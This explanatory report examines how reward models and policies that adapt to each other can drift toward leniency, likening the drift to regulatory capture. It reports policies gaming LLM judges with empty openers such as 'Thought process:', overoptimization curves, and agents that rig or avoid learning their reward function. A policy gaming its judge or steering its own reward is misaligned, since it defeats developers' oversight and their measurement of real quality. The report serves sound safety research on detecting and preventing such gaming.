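# Capture risk when reward models and policies adapt to each other

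## How reward models and policies are trained on each other

Developers train many AI systems with reinforcement learning. The system being trained, called the policy, produces an output, the output receives a numerical score, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In chess, the score can come straight from the rules. No such rule exists for good advice or a good short story, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to supply the score, or they ask a ready-made language model to do the grading. In this report, "judge" means either one.

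Every reward model makes mistakes, and training pushes the policy toward outputs that the reward model scores too highly. One remedy is to keep retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs while the policy trains on the reward model's scores. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this co-adaptation. It can keep the reward model accurate, but it can also shift the reward model toward approving whatever the policy produces. This resembles regulatory capture, a lasting change in a regulator's decisions toward the interests of those it regulates.

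### One turn of the loop

The best-known form of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For a chatbot, one turn goes like this:

1. The policy, a language model that already writes fluent text, produces two answers to the same prompt.
2. A person reads both and marks the better one.
3. Developers collect thousands of these comparisons and fit the reward model to them. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and fitting adjusts its parameters until the numbers predict people's choices. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)). Equal scores mean a coin toss; a lead of one point means about 73%.
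4. The policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters to raise the expected score. No person reads these answers. Many recipes subtract a penalty as the policy moves away from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how differently two models spread probability over possible outputs.

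With a frozen judge, developers repeat step 4 many times without returning to earlier steps. Under co-adaptation, they return to step 1 with the changed policy, collect new comparisons and retrain the judge before continuing.

A language-model judge gives a verdict instead of a numerical score. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the judge receives a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and prints YES if the response matches the reference and NO if it doesn't. The policy receives a reward of 1 for YES and 0 for NO. The judge's task looks easy because the prompt includes the correct answer.

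### Why a frozen judge fails

In one training run by Zhao and colleagues, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) while its KL divergence from the starting model surged. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", but the judge, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept answering YES.

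The team then tried ten such empty responses on a range of judges across five sets of reasoning questions, and measured the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that a judge accepts. On a set of questions from many subjects, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted "Thought process:" alone 67% of the time, LLaMA3-70B 73% and GPT-4o 29%. The same Qwen judge accepted a single colon on 49% of questions. Larger size gave no protection, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted "Thought process:" only 12% of the time. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help. Claude 4 accepted "Thought process:" on just 0.5% of these questions, so the weakness varied a great deal between judges of the same generation.

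This is exploitation, in which the policy finds outputs that a judge wrongly rates highly while the judge does not change. Qwen already rated empty openers too highly before the run began. The policy learned to write them during training because a short opener earned the same reward as a full solution and was far easier to produce.

A simple change to the training data mostly fixed the known failures. The team took 20,000 model-written solutions, cut each down to its first sentence, labelled them all NO and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. Judges trained on the mixture had false-positive rates at or near zero on most of the ten test responses, though on one question set the larger of the two judges still accepted a bare comma about 5% of the time. The ten responses did not appear in the added data, so the judges had learned something more general than a list of responses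 to reject. However, a fixed set of ten responses is an easier test than a policy that keeps searching for new responses the judge will wrongly accept.

A frozen reward model also fails in a slower way, called staleness. It loses accuracy as the policy's outputs move away from its training data. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, explains that a reward model trained on the initial model's mostly low-scoring outputs becomes miscalibrated at the high scores the policy later reaches. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the reward model learns that length is good, and this rule holds until the policy starts writing answers longer than any in that data. In practice, exploitation and staleness reinforce each other, since a search for unearned reward is likely to succeed among unfamiliar outputs.

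Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, turned this into a curve. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgment. It labelled 100,000 comparisons; they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these and then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

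R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets how much early training improves real quality, and β sets how fast that return decays. The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1, and past that point further training against the frozen proxy makes the policy worse. Larger proxies had smaller β and so a later peak. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues expected the downturn to come mainly from staleness, meaning that proxies score outputs unlike their training data.

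The same pattern appears with language-model judges. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies against judges of several sizes and rated the results with a larger reference judge. One 4-billion-parameter judge, trained to reason before its verdict, agreed with the reference on 83% of a fixed test set, compared with 60% for the same model without that training. Yet the policy trained against the more accurate judge peaked at a rating of 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained against the less accurate judge was rated 542. The reference judge is itself a learned model, fitted to Reddit votes, so these ratings do not measure literary merit. They are still evidence against checking a judge once on a held-out test and then trusting it for the whole run.

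### From frozen judges back to updated ones

In early work, the reward model kept learning while the policy trained. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents for Atari games and simulated robots. Each agent acted and learned from predicted reward while people compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long and the reward predictor was fitted to all comparisons so far. To test whether the steady supply of labels mattered, the team also tried gathering every comparison at the start of training. On Pong, the predictor then sometimes captured only part of the game, and the agent, maximising that part, learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless identical volleys.

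Language-model developers nevertheless tended to fit a reward model once and freeze it, largely because each new round of human labels takes money and time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic showed a drawback of freezing the model. They split their comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised policies against one model while also scoring them with the other. The two models' scores agreed until roughly 150,000 training samples, after which the model used to train the policies gave higher scores than the other.

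They attributed the problem to having too little data about very good answers, so they used the policy to produce some. About once a week they had crowdworkers compare answers from their latest policies, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained new reward models and then new policies. Reinforcement learning narrows the range of a policy's answers, so they deployed several snapshots at once to keep the data varied. A controlled test showed that the improvement was not simply due to more data. With two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose data included outputs from the updated models. Answers from newer policies were also harder for the reward model to compare. The final reward model picked the human favourite 74% of the time among answers from the original models and 67% among answers from the newest policies.

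In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) updated the reward model during training without new human feedback. They objected that a frozen reward model cannot improve while the policy does, so they used one model as both. They started with Llama 2 70B and a small set of human-written and human-ranked examples. The model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each out of five, and the best and worst became a training pair for the next version. Across three versions, the model's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, although the later rounds contained no further examples of judging.

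That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the test used a fixed collection of human-ranked answers rather than the model's own later ones, and by the third version the model's answers had more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues did prefer the later versions in a small blind comparison, but they left open whether reward hacking (gaining reward without doing the task) can occur in their setup.

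Self-judging has since been used to train models for products such as Kimi, the assistant from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One of Kimi's models, K2, acted as its own critic during training on tasks without checkable answers, such as writing a research report. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that retraining a reward model on the tricks a policy had discovered did not prevent reward hacking in experiments on counselling and creative writing. Wang and colleagues warn that a judge and policy that adapt to each other without outside grounding can settle on shared shortcuts.

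### Four choices in any update

"Updating the judge" can therefore mean very different things, depending on whose outputs the developer trains the judge on, whose labels identify the good outputs, whose parameters the judge runs on, and how often it changes.

| | Whose outputs | Whose labels | Whose parameters | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | The agent's, throughout training | People's | A separate network | Continuously |
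| Bai and colleagues | Older models' and recent policies', mixed | People's | A separate model, trained anew each round | About weekly |
| Yuan and colleagues | The latest model's own | The model's own, after a human-labelled start | The policy's own | Once per round |

The designs differ most in the label column. A human comparison is an outside anchor, meaning a label or measurement that neither the policy nor the judge produced and neither can alter. The self-rewarding design starts with such an anchor, but its influence fades as training continues. When the policy and the judge share parameters, each change to the policy also changes the judge, whether or not anyone meant to update it. A judge that is rarely updated goes out of date, while one that is constantly updated keeps changing the reward the policy is learning from, which is why Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms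 that tolerate a changing reward.

The theoretical case for updating the reward model depends on the same choices. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a training run of total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β d log k to the final gold score. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which means each new reward model must be as reliable on the new policy's outputs as the first was on the old policy's. That is a reasonable hope when people provide fresh labels, but it is in doubt when the labels come from models inside the training loop.

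### Measuring the gap between judge and truth

A training log usually shows how much the judge approves, and approval can rise because the policy got better or because the judge got easier to please. Separating the two takes some arithmetic. Let accuracy be the share of the policy's outputs that are in fact correct, and let the false-negative rate be the share of correct outputs that the judge rejects. Then

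pass rate = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate,

and the judge–truth gap is the pass rate minus the accuracy.

Suppose a policy gets 60 of 100 answers right, and the judge accepts 54 of the right answers and 10 of the 40 wrong ones. The judge's false-negative rate is 10% and its false-positive rate is 25%. The pass rate is 64%, 4 points above the policy's true accuracy. After several updates, the policy still gets 60 right, and the judge still accepts 54 of those, but it now accepts 30 of the wrong ones. The pass rate has risen to 84%, and the gap to 24 points. Someone who saw only the pass rate and assumed the judge's error rates hadn't changed would conclude that the policy was now right about 91% of the time.

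The gap can be misleading on its own. A judge that wrongly rejects 6 answers and wrongly accepts 6 has a gap of zero despite making 12 errors. The gap can also change when only the policy changes. If the judge keeps its original error rates while the policy's accuracy falls from 60% to 20%, the gap widens from 4 points to 18. The false-positive rate should therefore be reported alongside the gap.

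A judge's false-positive rate can rise even when the judge is frozen, because the policy can learn to make the kinds of mistake that the judge has always missed. Leniency drift is a change in the judge itself that makes it accept more wrong outputs. To detect it, developers have to keep the old version of the judge and run both versions on the same outputs, with correct labels from outside the training loop.

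## What regulatory capture is, and what causes it

Regulatory capture is the government counterpart of leniency drift in a judge. An agency that exists to restrain an industry comes to decide in the industry's favour over the years. Scholars have studied this since the 1950s, and their explanations differ in a way that matters for reward models. Some assume an official who wants something the industry can give, such as money or a job, while others apply even to an official who wants only to do the work well.

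### What counts as capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use a demanding definition of capture. Rules or their enforcement must repeatedly favour the regulated industry at the public's expense, and this must happen "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Wallach quotes the full definition in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book.

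The word "repeatedly" separates capture from bribery. An inspector who takes money to pass one unsafe building is corrupt, but the agency's decisions as a whole may not have changed. Incompetence is harder to rule out. An overstretched inspectorate misses violations, and these errors all favor the industry even though it did nothing to cause them. That is a good reason for the definition to require that the industry acted. An agency that honestly agrees with an industry because the industry is right is still serving the public interest, so nobody can call an agency captured without first saying what the public interest required.

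Some officials at the US Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, took bribes and lavish gifts from the companies they regulated. But Christopher Carrigan, in a chapter that Wallach summarises, argues that the agency put energy production first because the public broadly wanted it to. If he is right, the corruption does not explain the agency's policy.

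Capture also comes in degrees. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter call capture strong when it leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, and weak when the regulation still does some net good. Suppose a safety rule brings benefits worth 100 and costs 60. If industry pressure destroys 30 of the benefit, the public is still 10 ahead and the capture is weak. If it destroys 50, the public is 10 worse off than without the rule and the capture is strong. Only strong capture justifies scrapping a rule, and Moss and Carpenter suspect that it is rare. Similarly, a reward model that has grown lenient may still be better than none.

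Moss and Carpenter also distinguish two kinds of capture by their aims. In the older kind, established firms use regulation to keep competitors out. In corrosive capture, which Moss and Carpenter think is now more common, firms press for weaker rules or weaker enforcement. Corrosive capture also more closely resembles a judge accepting more and more wrong outputs.

### Organised producers and scattered consumers

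The best-known account concerns the older kind. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation and that the regulation then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. (As Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in the article.)

Voters put up with this because each of them loses too little to fight it. One of Stigler's examples is the quota that then limited American oil imports. It cost the country $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, or roughly $25 per person. Hardly anyone will study oil policy to save $25, let alone organise a campaign, while a refiner has good reason to do both. The quota was also wasteful, since $2.5 billion in cash would have benefited the industry just as much. But cash attracts new refiners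 who want a share of it, so Stigler expected industries with political power to seek control over entry instead. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

Stigler also ran a statistical test, using the weight limits that 48 states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. States set looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railway hauls were long (so trucks threatened the railways less), and where the roads were good. Together, these three measures accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern fits the theory, but good roads are also a legitimate reason to allow heavier trucks. Moss and Carpenter no longer accept simple correlations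 between interests and rules as sufficient evidence of capture.

Sam Peltzman broadened the theory in 1976 to include officials who weigh several groups against each other, and in this version business does not always win. In an essay for *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, Peltzman concedes that industries have often fought the creation of new regulators, which fits poorly with the claim that industries acquire their regulators. The theory is better at explaining what happens after a regulator is created, when the industry has more reason than any other group to stay involved.

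The same essay describes how organised producers lost their powerful hold on freight policy. In 1970–71 Peltzman sat on a government committee that wanted more competition in rail and truck freight. Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House, had the plan killed because truckers and their union had frightened the party's members. In 1975 Ford, by then president, revived it, and within about five years every item on the committee's agenda was law. Inflation and the cost of bankrupt railways had made the old arrangement too expensive to keep.

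### Capture without payment

An agency can favour an industry just because the industry knows more. Nolan McCarty modelled regulation so complex that the regulator must get specialised information from the firms it regulates. The resulting rules can favour those firms even when the regulator cares only about the public. Moss and Carpenter conclude from this that an industry's gains do not prove capture, since banning the activity or leaving it unregulated might be worse for everyone. McCarty assumes that a regulator could learn a rule's true effects by spending enough, and that firms fully understand the harm they do. Wallach doubts both assumptions. If firms don't understand the harm either, consulting them more closely will not help the regulator.

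Hiring outside experts may not solve the problem either. Luigi Zingales argues that business has captured academic economists too, because economists need data that only companies hold and may hope for seats on corporate boards. A regulator who consults them for a neutral opinion could then be hearing the industry's view indirectly. Wallach finds Zingales's use of the word "capture" rather wild, and it does stretch the definition a long way, but economists do depend on industry data.

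James Kwak describes another route, cultural capture, which doesn't even require a bargain. Regulators come to share the industry's outlook and sincerely believe that what helps the industry helps the public. According to Kwak, this happens because they start to see themselves as part of the same group as the people they regulate, defer to high-status executives, and go easy on people they deal with face to face. Kwak accepts that cultural capture may not meet the editors' definition, which requires intent.

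Bribes and job prospects can't influence a reward model, so these routes to capture, which don't involve payment, have the most obvious parallel in training. A reward model retrained on a policy's outputs learns much of what answers look like from the system it is supposed to assess.

### The three-tier model

The economist Jean Tirole framed the problem as a contract. Tirole (1985) argued in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper that became a 1986 article, that coalitions inside an organisation can reduce both supervisors' effort and the information that travels up the hierarchy. Laffont and Tirole (1988) applied the idea to regulation in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, which became a journal article in 1991.

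There are three parties. The principal, Congress, sets the rules and everyone's pay. The supervisor, a regulatory agency, has the time and expertise to investigate. The firm is a monopoly that knows more about its own costs than anyone else. In AI training, the developer is the principal, the judge is the supervisor, and the policy is the firm.

The firm's costs depend on whether its technology is good or bad and on how hard its managers work to reduce them. Congress sees only the total. A firm with good technology can therefore work less, let its costs rise to those of a firm with bad technology, and keep the unearned benefit, which economists call a rent. The agency investigates and, with some probability, finds proof of which technology the firm has. It can give Congress the proof, or hide it and report that it found nothing, but it cannot forge proof.

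If the proof shows that the firm has bad technology, the firm has no rent to lose and doesn't care whether the agency discloses it. If the proof shows good technology, the firm loses its rent, R, when the agency discloses it, so the firm would spend up to R to keep the agency silent.

Buying silence is inefficient, however. To give the agency something worth 1, the firm must spend 1 + k. The extra k reflects the legal risk of a bribe, the fact that an official would rather have the money than a dinner of the same price, and the discomfort of an official who believes in public service. Write s₁ for the agency's pay when it discloses the proof and s₀ for its pay when it reports nothing. An agency that stays silent loses s₁ − s₀, and making up that loss costs the firm (1 + k)(s₁ − s₀). The firm has nothing to gain from a deal when

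(1 + k)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ R, or equivalently s₁ − s₀ ≥ R / (1 + k).

(Laffont and Tirole write Φ(e) for the stake and λ_f for k.) With R = 100 and k = 0.25, Congress must pay the agency a bonus of at least 100 / 1.25 = 80 for disclosing, on top of the ordinary pay it gets even when it finds nothing. If the bonus were only 70, the firm could buy the agency's silence for 87.5 and come out 12.5 ahead. If k were zero, the bonus would have to be the full 100, so Congress would pay the agency as much as it took back from the firm.

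In this model, Congress loses nothing by limiting itself to pay schemes under which no bribes occur. The possibility of collusion still leaves Congress worse off, because it pays bonuses and adopts weaker rules to prevent collusion. Laffont and Tirole call actual attempts at capture the tip of the iceberg. An agency may have a clean record because of these precautions, so the record is poor evidence that they are unnecessary.

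### Paying for truth, taxing side deals, shrinking the stake

The inequality contains three quantities, and Congress can work on any of them.

It can raise s₁ − s₀, paying the agency to report the truth. The money has to come from taxes, which distort the economy. Laffont and Tirole put the resulting waste at around 30 cents per dollar raised in the United States, so a bonus of 80 wastes about 24. The scheme also depends heavily on the assumption that proof cannot be forged. If the agency could invent evidence against the firm, the bonus would reward that too.

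It can raise k, so that side deals deliver less for what they cost. The necessary bonus falls to 50 at k = 1 and to 25 at k = 3. Laws against bribery and limits on later employment both raise k, but limits on employment have a drawback, since industries need people who understand them and such people are scarce. The law also barely restricts much of the influence a firm can have. A firm can be friendly, avoid criticising the agency in public, or work through a politician with influence over the agency.

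The remaining option, which Laffont and Tirole emphasise, is to shrink the rent R by asking a firm with bad technology for less effort to cut costs. The rent exists because Congress compensates that firm for its effort, and a firm with good technology can collect the same compensation with less effort. Suppose good technology lowers the cost of each unit by 10, and lowering it by a further e through effort costs the managers e²/2. If Congress asks the bad-technology firm for an effort of 15, a good-technology firm can match the result with an effort of 5, and it gains 112.5 − 12.5 = 100. If Congress asks for only 10, the good-technology firm can match the result with no effort, but it gains only 50. Halving the rent in this way reduces the agency's bonus from 80 to 40 at k = 0.25.

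The drawback is that a firm with bad technology now has less reason to control its costs, and prices go up. Congress has moved toward a "cost-plus" contract, which reimburses whatever the firm spends. The firm with good technology also loses, because its rent is smaller than it would be if it couldn't influence the agency. In the extreme case, Congress can refuse to let a bad-technology firm operate at all. A good-technology firm then gains nothing by imitating one, so it has no stake in influencing the agency. The closest equivalent in training would be to make less of the policy's reward depend on the judge's approval, which would also weaken the push toward good outputs.

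One might hope that a rival lobby would balance the industry. Laffont and Tirole tested this by adding residents who suffer from the pollution that production causes. When Congress is in the dark about the firm's technology, it settles for lower output from a bad-technology firm, which means less pollution. So the residents also gain from an agency that hides proof, in their case proof that the technology is bad. Congress must now pay for disclosure whichever way the evidence points, and the two pressures add up instead of cancelling. Consumers who want high output have no such power, because they gain nothing from the agency's silence. What gives a group its influence here is a stake in keeping Congress ignorant, so adding more interested parties is no remedy in itself. (Groups that search for wrongdoing and expose it are a different matter.)

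### How leniency builds up over time

The three-tier model describes a single round and assumes that the firm and the agency will keep an illegal bargain. Other theories try to explain why they would keep it and why capture might worsen over time.

Wallach credits Marver Bernstein, among other political scientists, with first developing capture theory in the 1950s. Bernstein described a life cycle for regulatory agencies. Public anger at an industry leads to the creation of an agency, which at first enforces the law energetically. Then the public loses interest, the agency settles into routine dealings with the industry, and eventually it mainly protects the businesses it was supposed to restrain. This account describes the decline more than it explains it, and not all agencies follow the pattern. A study by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, summarised by Moss and Carpenter, found that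 enforcement of American mine-safety law responded to changes in political leadership and to public attention, so enforcement could recover as well as decline.

David Martimort (1999) built a formal theory of the decline. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) describes how it differs from the earlier models. In his model, no court will enforce a side deal between the firm and the agency, so they honour it only as long as each values their future dealings. Congress cannot commit to future payments to the agency. Martimort used these assumptions to explain why regulation becomes less efficient over time, and to derive the cost of side deals (the k above) instead of assuming it.

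De Chiara and Schwarz ask instead how a firm can win over officials who each serve only briefly and have no shared history with it. In their model, the firm regularly proposes a new product that may be dangerous. An expert at the agency looks for evidence of danger and can hide any that turns up. Suppose each product earns the firm 100, half of the products are dangerous, and a dangerous one does 150 of damage. Without evidence, it makes sense to approve a product, since the expected damage of 75 is less than the 100 it earns. If the expert always finds the danger and reports it, society gains 50 per product on average, compared with 25 if the expert hides it.

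The firm wants experts to believe that it will reward silence. Suppose the reward is a job on terms that cost the firm 40 more than the expert's work is worth. Once the product is approved, the firm can save 40 by breaking its promise. But hiring is public, so later experts will see that the firm didn't reward silence and will report any danger they find. The firm then loses an average of 30 per product, because half of its products are dangerous and each hidden danger would have netted it 60. After two products, its average loss exceeds what it saved. A firm that is patient and deals with the agency often will therefore keep its word, and experts can rely on it.

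A secret bribe does nothing for the firm's reputation, because later experts cannot see whether the firm paid, and so an expert has little reason to trust it. If the firm publicised the bribe, it would invite an investigation and might lose the approval. But a firm can respectably explain a job offer by saying that the former official is good at the work. Nobody has to mention a bargain, since each expert can see what happened to the previous ones, so whistleblowers have little to report and protecting them does little to help. Tougher rules against bribery may also just encourage firms to offer jobs instead. De Chiara and Schwarz suggest this as one reason why bribery is common in poorer countries and the "revolving door" between agency and industry is common in richer ones.

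They don't recommend banning officials from industry jobs completely, because industry can make good use of what officials know, and officials may accept lower salaries when they expect a well-paid job later. Their usual remedy is a conditional ban, under which an expert may join the firm only after reporting evidence against it. The firm then can't reward an expert's silence with a job. The ban can backfire where the firm influences how safe its products are. A firm that wants to hire an expert needs that expert to find evidence against it, which gives it a reason to invest less in safety.

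### What would prove it

Meeting Carpenter and Moss's definition requires a defensible account of what the public interest required, evidence that decisions repeatedly shifted away from it and toward the industry's interests, and evidence that the industry intended and caused the shift. Carpenter and Moss admit, in a footnote that Wallach highlights, that probably no case meets this standard without controversy. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board of the early 1970s comes closest, but they find the evidence even in that case weaker than its reputation suggests.

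Some famous cases have held up much worse. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasting. Later writers saw that established stations stood to benefit and concluded that those stations had shut out competition. Moss and Jonathan Decker checked the record and found that radio engineers had worried about interference, manufacturers had worried that existing sets would become obsolete, and broadcasters were divided, with some among the strongest supporters of expansion.

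Scholars have long criticized this kind of reasoning. Posner's *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974) found significant weaknesses in both the theory of capture and the research behind it. Dal Bó's review of the field, *Regulatory Capture* (2006), still called evidence on the causes and consequences of capture "scarce". Moss and Carpenter think that remains broadly true, though less so than it was.

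Wallach objects to how people use the word. Someone who calls an agency captured can avoid having to show that its policy is bad, because they can dismiss anyone who defends the policy as another victim of industry influence. One chapter of the book inferred capture at the US Department of Transportation from an industry's heavy and consistently successful participation in rule-making. Wallach points out that the data would look the same if the industry had had the better arguments. The concept of cultural capture is especially open to this abuse, because it treats an official's sincere agreement with the industry as a possible symptom of capture.

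An official's sincerity therefore can't show whether they have been captured. Laffont and Tirole (1989), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, a companion to their capture paper, say that it may be hard in practice to tell an official's own preferences from those that come from social class or collusion. The evidence has to come from the official's decisions and their consequences.

A study of American patent examiners by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, which De Chiara and Schwarz describe, shows how this can work. Examiners granted more patents to the law firms they later joined. They might have preferred to join firms that file strong applications, but the difference shrank when outside events such as recessions made hiring less likely, and there is no obvious reason a recession would change the relative merit of one firm's applications. These patents also received substantially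 fewer citations, which suggests that the examiners had held them to a lower standard. De Chiara and Schwarz call this suggestive evidence of capture, which seems about right. They also cite a study by Elisabeth Kempf that suggests the revolving door can reward competence too, since the more accurate credit-rating analysts at Moody's were more likely to move to the investment banks whose deals they rated.

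An honest change of mind should look different from capture in three ways. It should follow new evidence or a new argument that an outsider can examine. It should benefit firms with no jobs to offer and no friends at the agency as much as firms that have both. Decisions under the new view should turn out at least as well as the old ones, on a measure that neither the agency nor the industry controls. If leniency instead rises and falls with the prospect of a reward, or with an official's contact with the firm, and outcomes get worse, capture is the better explanation. Cultural capture involves no reward to trace, so the evidence for it has to come from contact and outcomes.

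A retrained reward model can also accept more outputs because it has learned to recognise correct answers it used to reject. In that case, on a fixed set of outputs, its false-negative rate falls and its false-positive rate does not rise.

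## How a judge with no interests can become lenient

Nobody can bribe a reward model, and it has no career to protect. If it grows lenient during training, the cause must lie in how developers update it. The argument for expecting this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training selects the policy for high scores from the judge.
2. The policy's outputs, or the judge's verdicts on them, determine the judge's next update.
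3. Nothing outside the loop corrects that update.
4. Therefore the judge comes to accept more wrong outputs.

The premises also suggest why the judge's errors would lean toward leniency rather than strictness. Suppose a policy gets 60 of 100 answers right and the judge wrongly accepts 10 of the other 40. Training makes accepted answers more likely, including the kinds of wrong answer that the judge accepts, so a later batch might contain 25 wrong answers that it accepts and 15 that it rejects. This is only exploitation, because the judge has not changed yet. If developers then retrain the judge on its own verdicts, those 25 wrong answers enter its training data labelled as good. The judge may then start to accept similar answers that it used to reject, which is leniency drift. Wrongly rejected answers don't accumulate in the same way, because the policy learns to stop producing them.

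### Capture without a motive

Training reinforces whatever scored well, so a policy can come to score higher without the intent that Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires. The term may still seem wrong for a judge with no interests and a policy with no intentions.

Capture through information, as in McCarty's model, is a closer parallel because it needs no bribe. If the policy has stopped producing some kind of good answer, the data for retraining the judge contain no examples of it. When the policy constantly produces one kind of bad answer, the new data contain many examples, and their effect on the judge depends on how they are labelled.

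The parallel with regulatory capture isn't exact. A regulator knows that a firm has a stake in the outcome and can discount its evidence. Standard training procedures treat every labelled example alike, so developers have to decide which examples to discount and by how much. But developers can compare a judge with an earlier version of itself, which nobody can do with an official.

### High scores without exploitation

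Reinforcement learning selects for high scores by design, so premise 1 is hard to dispute. But it doesn't follow that the policy will find outputs that the judge overrates. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, tuned so that its estimates match how often answers are correct. The policy, the small language model Qwen3-1.7B, trained on these scores, and all 25,600 answers in each run were checked against an answer key. The judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat. A more conventional judge built on the same underlying model also did not overrate answers on average. Its rewards fell further below the true accuracy, by 9 to 13 percentage points.

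An average can hide errors that cancel out. If a judge underrates right answers, its average score can fall below the true accuracy even when it overrates some wrong ones. A small policy in a short run may also not search much for answers the judge overrates. Still, these runs show that exploitation is not inevitable.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates a good deal of error in the reward, but its own runs leave some doubt about whether the policies exploited the judges. On the PRBench benchmark, answers grew toward the limit of 5,000 tokens with every judge tried, and by the end of training the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of them. These runs had no effective KL penalty to hold the policy near its starting point. The longer answers may have been more useful, or the policies may have learned that the judges reward length, and the stored outputs are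 not enough to tell which.

### Learning processes that a policy can steer

Under Premise 2, the policy has some influence over what the judge becomes. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out what kinds of influence are possible when an agent learns its reward function while maximising it. The paper defines a learning process as a rule that takes the full history of the agent's actions and observations and assigns a probability to each candidate reward function. When developers update a reward model during training, the history consists of the policy's outputs and the feedback on them, and the rule is the procedure that fits the reward model.

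In the running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1, so the child gets more reward if the answer is "banker".

A learning process is unriggable if the agent cannot change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. Whatever has happened so far, the expected final reward function has to be the same for every policy the agent might follow. A process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function is a fact about the world, which the agent's actions can reveal but not alter. In symbols, each possible world μ must fix a probability P(R | μ) for each reward function R, and after a history h the agent's belief must be the average over the worlds that remain possible:

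P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over all worlds μ.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. The child's case depends on what the parents would say:

| What the parents would say | What the choice of parent does | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with banker and doctor equally likely | Nothing, since both give the same answer | Yes | Yes |
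| Each says either with equal chance, independently | Decides the answer when they disagree, but leaves the odds at one half | Yes | No |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor, for certain | Decides the answer | No | No |

When the parents' answers are independent, the child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" from either one, so it cannot push the result in a chosen direction. The process is still influenceable, because the result can depend on which parent the child asks. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is the right career, while one who asks the father becomes certain that medicine is, and no fact about that world could make both conclusions correct.

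Unriggability rules out deliberate steering, and it also stops an agent from choosing an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the mother is certain to say banker and the father doctor, and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 that follows from asking the father. But asking her is worse under both reward functions. It gives 9 under the banker's, where 10 was possible, and 0 under the doctor's, where 1 was possible. Armstrong and colleagues prove that this never happens when the agent's learning process is unriggable.

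An agent can reverse its goal even when the learning process is unriggable. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two reward functions without swapping sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward function has a probability of one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does better by swapping, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one. An uninfluenceable process would not allow the swap.

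An agent can also gain by refusing to learn. Armstrong and colleagues built the career example as a small grid in which an agent walks to a parent to ask which career to choose, then to a pile of money or a stethoscope. Until it asks, it values the two careers equally. When both parents were certain to say doctor, the agent avoided them and took the money, for a reward of 4.9 by the standard it held before asking and −0.1 by the correct one. An agent given a version of the learning process that it could not influence went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

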